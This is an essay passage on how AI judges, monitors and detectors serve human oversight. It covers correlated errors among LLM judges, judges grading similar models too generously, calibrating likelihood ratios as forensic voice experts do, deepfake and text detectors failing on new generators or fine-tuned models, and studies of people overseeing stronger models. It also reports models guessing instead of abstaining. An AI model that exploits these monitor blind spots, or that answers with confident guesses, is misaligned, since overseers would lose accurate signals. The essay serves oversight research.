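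### When perception is a matter of degree

Real judges don't always sort outputs into separate classes. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, allowed for people who can't tell A from B or B from C, but can tell A from C. His example was a row of 401 cups of coffee, the first with one cube of sugar and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. A drinker might not notice the difference between any two neighbouring cups, but would certainly notice it between the first and the last, which has five cubes. No partition of the cups into classes can describe this drinker, because if neighbouring cups always shared a class, all 401 would be in the same one.

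A weaker version of the lemma still holds. If two answers produce the same perceptions with the same probabilities, they also produce the same verdicts with the same probabilities, whatever the rubric or incentive. If the probabilities of the perceptions differ even slightly, the probabilities of the verdicts can differ too, and collecting more verdicts makes that difference easier to detect.

A new judge can help either by perceiving something the existing judges miss or by making different random mistakes. Mahran's claim that "two monitors that draw the same distinctions are one monitor" is therefore wrong. The pooling formula shows that two listeners who are both slightly, and equally, sensitive to voice clones do better together than either does alone if their errors are independent. Mahran accepts that the criterion leaves out this benefit of averaging votes. If the existing judges have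 no sensitivity at all to a difference, only a judge who can perceive it will help.

For repeated verdicts from one AI model, though, Mahran's claim is nearly right. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked the same models for several verdicts on each item. Errors correlated across samples at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Taking a majority of five verdicts instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

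A judge whose errors correlate weakly with those of other judges may still perceive nothing new. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with known winners. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A larger panel of six strong models was equivalent to 1.9. Adding five much weaker models, which were right only 66% of the time, doubled this to 3.8 but raised the accuracy of the panel's majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below the 93.3% that the original three achieved.

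A judge who tossed a coin would also have made errors unrelated to the other judges' errors, and so raised the effective number of judges, without being able to tell any pair apart. The weaker models did contribute something, since the mixed panel was the most accurate on a second dataset. But an overseer should check whether a new judge correctly decides cases the others get wrong, as well as how often their errors coincide.

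Giving a judge more information can also make its verdicts worse, even though in the theory more information never reduces what the judge can tell apart. Kumar and colleagues found that showing judges the source article improved their precision (the share of their complaints that point to a real error), but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. The judges may have treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes. Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from a related theory of control also failed, so theories of this kind are a better guide to what is impossible than to how well a real judge will do.

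### Judges that resemble the system they judge

A judge with the same blind spots as the system it judges is likely to grade it too generously. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with nine judges and 39 models. The models answered thousands of difficult questions twice, once by choosing from a list and once in their own words. The judges marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice results to measure each model's accuracy and how closely its mistakes resembled each judge's.

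Goel and colleagues measured how similar models were by correcting their agreement for chance, much as kappa does, but based the correction on each model's accuracy. They counted two wrong answers as agreement only if the answers were the same.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of the correlation arose because more accurate models also resembled the judges more, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice questions, 51% to 41%. The models are now old, and the researchers say they have shown correlation, not causation.

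A judge can share a model's mistake even when it can tell the right answer from the wrong one. If both believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the judge can easily tell "Sydney" from "Canberra" but will mark "Sydney" correct. Mahran's explanation of the result, that judges can't see mistakes that stay within one of their own classes, doesn't cover this case. Mahran's definition makes the problem worse, because it counts any system that can copy its input as able to tell every input from every other. Most language models can copy text, so their errors in judging it would nearly all be failures of competence, which the theory barely covers.

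The theory becomes more useful if we define the classes by the judge's verdicts, which are usually all that an overseer receives. The mistaken judge then puts "Sydney" for Australia in the same class as "Paris" for France, because it accepts both. A judge who knows some geography separates them and so meets the criterion for being worth adding. On this reading, the theory would predict Goel and colleagues' result. But the remedy depends on the cause, because a judge who can't see a difference needs more information, while one with a false belief needs correcting. A debater who points to the right evidence might help with either.

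More recent evidence also suggests that judges struggle to detect the mistakes of models like themselves. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), judges compared answers written with and without a user's feedback, in cases where the feedback should have improved the answer. Gemini-3.1-Pro chose the better answer 80.8% of the time when Qwen3-8B had written both, but only 54.6% of the time when Gemini-3-Flash had. The drop could be due to blind spots that the two Gemini models share, or to Gemini-3-Flash making subtler mistakes because it is stronger than Qwen3-8B.

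Choosing a judge from another company does not reliably avoid shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each came from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike. People's errors may vary more. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the "correct" answers were the majority view of 100 human annotators.

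## How should an instrument report its findings?

An instrument may detect a difference that every judge on a panel misses, but an overseer can't act on a score of 8 without knowing how strong that evidence is. Forensic scientists who compare voices have spent about 25 years learning to turn such scores into statements that a court can use. Most of their method also applies to AI detectors and AI judges, including the rule about when not to give a number.

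### From two recordings to a ratio

The system that outperformed Basu and colleagues' listeners first uses a neural network to turn each clip into a long list of numbers, called an x-vector, that summarises how the speaker sounds. A statistical model then keeps the combinations of numbers that vary between speakers and gives less weight to those that vary with recording conditions, such as a telephone line or an echoing room. A second model compares the lists from two clips and produces a score, which is high when the voices are similar in ways that few other speakers share.

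In theory this score is already the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. In practice its size is unreliable, because the model's assumptions about speech are only roughly true. The last step, calibration, corrects it with logistic regression:

ln(LR) = a + b × score

The number b stretches or shrinks the scores, and a shifts them all towards one answer. The researchers run the system on many pairs with known answers and choose the a and b that make the ratios fit those answers best. If same-speaker and different-speaker pairs get equal weight, these values give the lowest Cllr on those pairs.

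Suppose a is −1 and b is 0.5. A score of 8, taken literally, means a ratio of e⁸, or about 3,000. After calibration it means e³, or about 20. A score of 2 looks like mild evidence for "same speaker" (a ratio of about 7), but calibration reduces the ratio to 1, which is no evidence either way.

Calibration only corrects the stated strength of the scores. It leaves them in the same order, so it can't help the system tell two voices apart. The same two numbers, a and b, could also correct a person's answers. A reviewer who is always too cautious needs a b above 1, and one who leans towards "different" needs a positive a.

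When there are few known pairs, every same-speaker pair may happen to score higher than every different-speaker pair. The best-fitting b is then infinite, and the system would report certainty after a handful of tests. Basu and colleagues guarded against this with a version of logistic regression that pulls the ratios towards 1.

### The test must resemble the case

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, and the hypothesis that someone else spoke is incomplete until we specify who that could be. Suppose two recordings share an unusual vowel. This happens 90% of the time when both recordings are of the same man, 45% of the time when they are of two men from Newcastle, and 3% of the time when they are of two men from anywhere in England. The ratio is 2 (0.90/0.45) if the speaker must have come from Newcastle, and 30 (0.90/0.03) if he could have come from anywhere in England. Both ratios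 are correct, but they assume different groups of possible speakers, which forensic scientists call relevant populations.

*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) records the agreement of thirteen researchers, practitioners and lawyers that a practitioner should tell the court which population they chose, then calibrate and validate the system on speakers from that population, in conditions like those of the case. If one recording is a noisy phone call and the other a police interview, every test pair should contain one of each. The test should exclude anyone whose voice was used to train or calibrate the system, because including them would make the results look too good.

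These conditions strongly affect the score. On full-length recordings of 46 and 126 seconds, Basu and colleagues' system had a Cllr of 0.21, half its score on the 15-second clips. A practitioner who quoted 0.21 for a 15-second clip would greatly overstate how well the system performs at that length.

The number of speakers also matters, and a large number of pairs can obscure how few speakers there were. Basu and colleagues told some participants that the system's validation used 87,480 different-speaker pairs. All of those pairs came from 61 men. If those 61 were unusually easy to tell apart, pairing them in more ways would not reveal it.

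Morrison and colleagues accept that whether the test data are close enough to the case is still a matter of opinion. They want the practitioner to say so, and to describe the data well enough for another expert to disagree. They also want the practitioner to decide before the system compares the recordings in the case, since knowing the result could bias the decision. If no suitable data exist and the practitioner can't collect any, they recommend abandoning the comparison.

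Few AI developers follow the last recommendation, which would rule out some numbers they may be tempted to report. Testers can measure a likelihood ratio for an instrument that scores computer code for bugs, because they can plant bugs, although planted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones. They can't yet do the same for an instrument that scores an AI agent's reasoning for signs of scheming. Nobody has a large collection of natural cases in which a model is known to have been scheming, so a "probability of scheming" from such an instrument is untested.

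The *Consensus* covers only systems that take measurements and output numerical ratios. Practitioners who rely on trained listening have resisted attempts to extend its approach to them. *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023) rejects the view, which it attributes to Morrison, that there is only one acceptable way to show that a method works. It defends testing each expert's competence instead. Either approach would satisfy an overseer if it used enough known cases, because a reviewer, like a machine, can be calibrated from a record of right and wrong answers, but not from a certificate of competence alone.

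### How to read a Tippett plot

Cllr sums up a validation in one number, while a Tippett plot shows the whole range of likelihood ratios behind it, with the ratio on the horizontal axis. The curve that rises to the right shows the share of same-speaker pairs with a ratio at or below each value. The curve that rises to the left shows the share of different-speaker pairs with a ratio at or above it. The table gives five points on each curve for a hypothetical, perfectly calibrated system with a d′ of 2.

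| Likelihood ratio for "same speaker" | Same-speaker pairs at or below it | Different-speaker pairs at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.05% | 90% |
| 1/10 | 1.6% | 56% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.05% |

The row for a ratio of 1 gives the ordinary error rates. The system favours the wrong answer for 16% of same-speaker pairs and 16% of different-speaker pairs. The rows further out show how strongly it favours the wrong answer. Only 1.6% of different-speaker pairs get a ratio of 10 or more in favour of "same", and almost none get 100 or more.

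The plot also provides a quick check on calibration. In a calibrated system, at most 1 in 10 different-speaker pairs can have a ratio of 10 or more, and at most 1 in 100 can have a ratio of 100 or more, because the average ratio over these pairs must be 1. Weighting each ratio, P(evidence | same) / P(evidence | different), by P(evidence | different) gives P(evidence | same), which sums to 1 over all possible evidence. If 2% of different-speaker pairs had ratios of at least 100, they alone would bring the average to at least 2.

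Suppose the developer of the system in the table squared every ratio to make the ratios look more impressive. The error rates would stay at 16%, but 1.6% of different-speaker pairs would have ratios of 100 or more, which is over the limit. An overseer could spot the exaggeration from the plot without knowing how the system works.

### Why the expert stops at the ratio

The ratio depends on the recordings and the two hypotheses. The odds that the defendant was the speaker also depend on alibis, motives and how many other people could have made the call, and a voice expert has no special knowledge of these. If the expert did take them into account, an alibi might be counted twice, once in the expert's conclusion and again when the jury hears it.

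The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) based its 2015 *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* on this division of labour. Under the guideline, experts should consider at least two competing hypotheses and report how probable the findings are under each, not how probable the hypotheses are. The international standard ISO 21043, which gained parts on interpretation and reporting in 2025, takes a similar approach for forensic science in general.

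The division is even more useful for AI detectors, because one detector may serve many organisations. Suppose a detector flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine recordings. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18. On a platform where one recording in a hundred is fake, 10,000 recordings include 100 fakes. The detector flags 90 of those and 495 of the 9,900 genuine recordings, so 90 of the 585 flagged recordings, or 15%, are fake. That figure would be 67% if one recording in ten were fake, and 95% if half were. The detector's maker can't know what share of the recordings on a given platform are fake.

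Some detectors report a "probability of being fake". If a detector was built on equal numbers of fake and genuine recordings, a figure of 95% combines a likelihood ratio of 19 with even prior odds. On a platform where one recording in a hundred is fake, the same ratio gives a probability of about 16%. A user who doesn't know what prior odds the maker assumed can't make this correction.

The decision also belongs to the user, because it depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If checking a payment by phone costs £10 and paying a fraudster costs £1,000, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above about 1%. A 15% chance therefore easily justifies a phone call, but it is far too weak a reason to dismiss an employee.

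### Ratios, error rates and "inconclusive"

Forensic scientists still disagree about much of this. Morrison and Enzinger's *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison* (2019) describes several competing ways of drawing conclusions, including one in which the expert answers "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive". In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology favoured testing such answers. It wanted experts to tell juries how often examiners had wrongly declared a match. For fingerprints, it estimated that this could happen as often as 1 time in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another.

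Jurors can probably understand an error rate more easily than a likelihood ratio. But Basu and colleagues object that an error rate treats all matches alike, so ratios of 2 and 2,000 both count as "same speaker". Suppose the scores that the detector described above gives to fake and genuine recordings follow normal curves of equal width. A recording that is barely flagged then has a ratio of 1.7, while one with the average score for a fake has a ratio of about 72. If one recording in a hundred is fake, the first has a 2% chance of being fake and the second a 42% chance. Telling the user that both have a 15% chance discards most of what the detector measured.

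PCAST was right, though, that a ratio from an untested model or an expert's experience may be no more than a guess expressed as a number. The *Consensus* addresses this by requiring tests on known cases, much as PCAST wanted. An instrument can report a ratio for each item and also publish its error rates.

An error rate depends on how "inconclusive" answers are counted. In the FBI study that PCAST relied on for its lower figure, examiners made 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, wrongly declaring 6 matches and answering "inconclusive" 455 times. PCAST left out the inconclusive answers, which gives 1 error in about 600 comparisons; including them gives 1 in about 680. The difference is small here, but an examiner who answered "inconclusive" to every hard case could have a very low error rate and still be of little use.

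An "inconclusive" answer is also evidence. The same examiners answered "inconclusive" for about 31% of same-finger pairs and 11% of different-finger pairs, so the answer favoured "same finger" with a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, and a juror would be wrong to ignore it. A system that reports ratios doesn't need a separate "inconclusive" category, because a ratio near 1 already means the evidence is weak.

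### Does a ratio need its own margin of error?

If a detector flagged 5 of 100 genuine recordings in testing, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11%. With a hit rate of 90%, the ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate could then be anywhere from 8 to 55. If the detector had flagged 250 of 5,000 instead, the range for that ratio would narrow to between 16 and 20.

Some statisticians think the expert should report this range. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that a ratio depends on the expert's choice of data and model, so other people need to see how much it would change under other reasonable choices. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2016), in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty in the assessment of a likelihood ratio*, argue instead that a probability already expresses uncertainty. On their view, an expert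 with little data should report a ratio closer to 1, and a range around it would express the same doubt twice.

Taroni and colleagues have the stronger argument for a single decision, because a jury or a bank must act on one figure. But someone choosing between two detectors needs to know if one was tested on 100 recordings and the other on 5,000, which a single number doesn't show. The simplest remedy is to report one cautious ratio and the size of the test.

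### Words, numbers and lay readers

Many experts prefer to report the ratio in words. The ENFSI guideline includes a sample scale on which a ratio between 10 and 100 gives "moderate support" and one between 1,000 and 10,000 gives "strong support". The detector's flag has a ratio of 18, so it would be "moderate support" for the recording being fake. Readers could easily think this means the recording is probably fake, when the chance may be only 15%.

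Experiments suggest that people misread weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (2013), Martire, Kemp and colleagues gave summaries of a theft trial to 494 people in one experiment and 411 in another. Participants changed their minds much less than the expert's likelihood ratio justified. When the expert said in words that the evidence gave weak support for guilt, many became less inclined to think the defendant guilty. They may have assumed that the expert would have presented stronger evidence if there were any.

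*On the interpretation of likelihood ratios in forensic science evidence* (Martire et al., 2014), a follow-up with 404 people, compared numbers, words, a table and a visual scale as ways to express the strength of evidence. With numbers, people came closest to the strength the expert intended and were least likely to take weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it. This is a reason to report the number, but it doesn't show that people understood it. Basu and colleagues suspect that some of their listeners, when asked for a likelihood ratio, instead entered a number for how certain they felt.

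Unlike a court, an organisation overseeing AI can combine the detector's ratio with the rate of fakes or faulty outputs in its own work, which it knows roughly. It can then show reviewers the result: "Of every 100 items like this one, about 15 are fake." The detector's maker would still supply only the ratio.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

These calculations all assume that the detector performs as well in use as in testing. Two kinds of change can make this assumption false, with different effects.

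| Situation | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Ratio for a flag | Ratio for no flag | Chance that a flagged item is fake (1 in 100 fake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 90% | 5% | 18 | 1/9.5 | 15% |
| New generator | 50% | 5% | 10 | 1/1.9 | 9% |
| Poor recordings | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 1/8 | 4% |

(The figures are illustrative.)

The lack of a flag is mainly what becomes less reassuring when a recording might come from a generator that is new to the detector. When noise and compression make genuine recordings look odd, the main problem is that the detector's flags become less reliable. An organisation that worries about missing fakes should therefore retest the detector whenever a new generator appears, while one that accuses people should first test it on genuine recordings from its own phones.

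New generators cause problems for detectors. The detector that ran alongside Müller and Choong's listening game correctly classified more than 99% of the clips from four of the ten families of speech generator. Its accuracy was 83.7% for systems that generate speech the way a language model generates text, and 84.7% for diffusion systems, another recent design. Even these figures may overstate its accuracy on new fakes. The clips came from published collections, and the researchers trained the detector on a mixture of public and internal data, which may have included similar fakes. They warn that detectors generalise poorly to systems not represented in their training data.

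Text detectors can fail just as suddenly, as Pangram did when Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a single author's works. After such a change, the absence of a flag is almost no evidence of who wrote a passage.

Recordings from the field are even harder to classify. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) tested freely available detectors on fakes collected from social media. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item, so guessing gives 0.5. Compared with earlier benchmarks, AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A drop of that size would bring a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors and those retrained on the new material did better, but not as well as forensic analysts. Those fakes date from 2024, and current generators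 are better.

Calibration can reveal that a detector performs no better than chance, though it can't make the detector more accurate. If the developers recalibrated such a detector on field recordings, b would fall to nearly 0 and every ratio would be close to 1. Users would then know to look for other evidence. Without recalibration, the detector would keep reporting 99% confidence in its verdicts.

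### Calibrating AI judges

An AI model used as a judge is also an instrument, and its stated confidence is a score like any other. An overseer can collect its verdicts on cases with known answers, fit a and b, and convert later verdicts into ratios.

The need is greatest for panels. Suppose nine models are each right 80% of the time and all judge an answer correct. If their errors were independent, each verdict would contribute a likelihood ratio of 4, for a combined ratio of 4⁹, or about 260,000. But the nine models in Kohli's panel shared so many errors that, on one dataset, the odds that a unanimous verdict was right were only about 10 to 1. Anyone who multiplied the ratios would have been far too confident, and could have discovered this only by checking the verdicts against known answers.

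*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for deciding when to accept an AI judge's verdict. The judge imitates several human annotators, and its confidence is the share of them that agree. The researchers use cases that people have already labelled to find a confidence level above which the judge agrees with people at least, say, 80% of the time. When the judge's confidence is lower, a stronger model takes over, and if no model is confident enough, the method gives no verdict. On a set of chatbot comparisons, the method kept agreement above 80% while deciding almost 80% of cases, even though it used small, cheap models for many of them.

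The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones, which is the earlier requirement about relevant populations. It also covers only agreement with people, not correctness. If the annotators preferred long wrong answers to short right ones, a judge calibrated on their labels would confidently prefer the wrong answers too.

A judge should also decline to answer when it would only be guessing, and current models differ enormously in how often they do. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and measures how often they guess when they can't answer correctly. The figures below come from two of its 2026 reports, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*. The last column shows how far a user could trust an answer from each model if the model could answer half the questions correctly.

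| Model | Guesses when it can't answer correctly | Answers that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 63% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 67% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 90% |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 96% |

The last column doesn't rank the models, because they don't all know the same amount. It shows why the habit of guessing matters. If the models had the same knowledge, the first model's answers would be wrong more than a third of the time and the last model's about one time in 26. A model that guesses when recalling facts may not guess when judging someone else's work, so an overseer should test for guessing in that task before trusting a judge that always gives a verdict.

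### What American courts require

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already covers instruments whose results an expert presents. The party offering the expert's testimony must show that it more likely than not rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. If the expert used AI, the AI must meet the same standard.

Evidence law has a gap when AI output is offered without an expert witness. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt University writes in an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it. Proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would close the gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to such output.

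In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to take the proposal forward yet. Many commenters had found the term "machine-generated" too broad, and they disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it. The committee's revised draft applies to "artificial intelligence" and ordinarily requires an expert, but lets a court accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee wanted technology specialists to examine the draft that autumn. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Utah's legislature has already created a state Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, although the courts' own committee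 had been waiting for the federal rules to be settled, as Utah Courts' *URE Meeting Minutes* (2026) record.

The explanatory note to the revised federal draft resembles the *Consensus* in many ways. Under the note, trial judges should ask whether a system's training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. A system that nobody can explain may still qualify if validation shows a low error rate. But the note doesn't mention calibration, so a voice-comparison system that was usually right but greatly overstated the strength of its evidence could qualify because of its low error rate.

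Bellin would rather treat statements by AI as hearsay, which courts generally exclude unless an exception applies. The committee thinks hearsay rules suit AI poorly, because their remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. The committee's approach would be more useful to an overseer, because the committee asks for test results.

Fake evidence raises a separate problem because the party offering it doesn't admit that AI was involved. The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) but is keeping it in reserve. Under the draft, someone who alleges a deepfake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is fabricated. The other side must then show that the item is more likely than not authentic.

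One of the committee's reasons for waiting is a survey in which only 15 trial judges reported having dealt with the issue, out of 931 according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). This is weak evidence that deepfakes are rare in court, since judges could report only those that somebody had challenged. To test whether people would notice the others, Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including trial judges and lawyers, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts as authentic or AI-generated. According to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance, and legal training made no difference. They accepted synthetic audio too readily and dismissed genuine video too readily.

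Wang and colleagues would require the person raising the challenge to show only a "specific, articulable basis" for suspecting AI, after which courts would routinely consider technical screening among other checks. The threshold affects whether a detector's flag is enough to start an inquiry. If one exhibit in a hundred were fake, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 18 would leave a 15% chance of fabrication, which is too low for a reasonable person to find that the exhibit is fake. That flag alone should not trigger an inquiry under the committee's draft, but it might under Wang and colleagues' proposal, and the court could then look for better evidence.

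## Do judges do better when given an instrument's finding?

An instrument's likelihood ratio usually goes to a person, who can accept, adjust or ignore it. In most experiments, people given an instrument's finding do better than people without it but worse than the instrument alone, even though they have both the finding and the output itself to go on.

### Listeners who could see the system's ratio

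Basu and colleagues played their 61 pairs of clips to 57 new North American listeners, who also saw the system's likelihood ratio for each pair. Beforehand, the researchers explained what a likelihood ratio is, described how they had validated the system in the same recording conditions, and showed a Tippett plot of the results. Listeners could decide how much weight to give the ratio.

These listeners did much better than the North Americans who had only heard the clips, but none of them beat the system's Cllr of 0.42. The best listener scored 0.43, and the top scorers always stayed close to the system's numbers. Nobody copied the numbers exactly, though doing so would have matched the system's score.

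When answers were scored only as right or wrong, one of the 57 listeners beat the system, by 89% to 87%. That is a difference of one pair out of 61, and luck could easily explain it, since this was the best score among 57 people.

The researchers chose North Americans because they were the easiest to recruit. Australians had done better unaided, so they might have had more to add to the system's ratio. The listeners never learned which of their answers were right, so they couldn't find out when to rely on their own judgment. The experiment is good evidence that people with no known skill at a task shouldn't adjust a validated system's answers, but it is weaker evidence about people who have such a skill.

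One such person may have taken part in an earlier experiment. In *BUT HASR'12 EXPERIENCE*, Matějka, Glembek and colleagues (2013) showed ten people, most of them engineers at Brno University of Technology, an automatic system's scores and asked them to judge up to 20 pairs of recordings. The system was right on 70% or 75% of the pairs, depending on whether someone had first edited out silence and noise. Seven of the ten scored between 50% and 63%. One, a researcher who built such systems, got 16 out of 18 right (89%).

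He first listened to the quality of the recordings rather than the voices. If one recording was very poor and the two came from very different channels, he suspected that the system would score them as different speakers even when the speaker was the same. He compared short stretches of speech only at the end.

According to the published scores, this researcher reversed the system's verdict on the edited recordings four times and was right every time. Excluding scores of 0, the other nine people reversed it 56 times and were right 20 times, or 36%. The system was wrong on 30% of the pairs, so random reversals would have been right almost as often.

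Matějka and colleagues warn that there were too few pairs for firm conclusions. The listeners also knew that the organisers had picked pairs that automatic systems tended to get wrong. That knowledge, which people don't have in ordinary work, encouraged the listeners to reverse verdicts.

### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

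People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to copy its answers. When people identified birds, their accuracy rose from 81% alone to 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the AI. If so, human review helps an overseer least where the AI most outperforms the reviewers.

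Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. However, results varied greatly between experiments, and the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. Tasks that involved creating something showed a small but statistically insignificant gain. Tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, which is closer to what most judges do, showed a loss of 0.27.

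### Questioning the model under review

In the voice experiments, the instrument was separate from the recordings it assessed, but people who oversee an AI system often have to ask that same system for help because nobody else available knows enough. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested whether this could work in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used Ajeya Cotra's proposal, called sandwiching, in which non-experts try to get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do, and those answers are then checked by experts or against an answer key.

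Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with help from an Anthropic chatbot, and another 100 without it. One group had exam questions on specialised subjects. The other had questions on stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story.

| Task | People alone | Best result from the model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
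| Exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Questions about stories | 49% | 67% | 77% |

People who used the model scored higher than the model did alone and higher than they did without it. They asked it for individual facts before asking for an answer, and restarted the conversation to see whether its answers would contradict each other. In the reading task, they asked it for quotations and looked them up in the story.

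Each group had only four people. Bowman and colleagues had dropped a fifth person from each because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided, which was better than the model. The participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which overseers rarely do, although their accuracy hardly improved as they went along. Even when the group's combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

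### Where the gain came from

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these conversations and found that people who got an exam question right had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who got it wrong (5.6). The same pattern appeared in a second dataset from the same team. The researchers suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

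A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options scores about 57%, as these people did unaided. If they had instead accepted the model's answer to every question they didn't know, and it was right on 57% of those, as it was overall when simply asked, they would have scored

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

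which is what they scored with its help. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, compared with an actual score of 77%, so looking up quotations may have added something.

The calculation assumes that people knew exactly which answers they knew, and that the model did as well on the questions they found hard as on the others. Both assumptions are generous, so questioning the model may have helped more than the calculation suggests. People probably asked more about harder questions, so the longer conversations don't show that questioning caused mistakes. But if much of the gain came from questions people could already answer themselves, it will shrink as models get those questions right too. The chatbot in this experiment was far weaker than current models.

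Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and answered again. The instructions recommended the questioning techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75%. Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the rest on the questions the model had got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly different (73% compared with 69%).

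The conversations helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but they also raised people's confidence in wrong answers, which should have fallen. On average, they multiplied the odds people gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

For the second experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers, paid each at least $840, and gave them 48 questions over several weeks. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online without using AI. Half also received GPT-4's list of things to look up. Those with the list scored 73% and those without scored 74%, and neither group beat the model. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions would have helped.

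Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was true even of those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. A freelancer who found that one claim in the model's reasoning was true may have become surer of its conclusion, even though the mistake was elsewhere. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

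The experiment doesn't settle how much of the rise was due to bias. The questions that GPT-4 got wrong may also have been the ones with misleading search results, which would have misled even a careful researcher with no prior opinion. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare people's confidence on the same questions with and without the model's answer.

Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied three times as much as those of the freelancers who saw only the model's answer. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answer, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but seeing the answer may have brought both weak and strong researchers' scores closer to the model's own. An organisation that always shows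 its reviewers the AI's answer might never find out which of them could do better without it.

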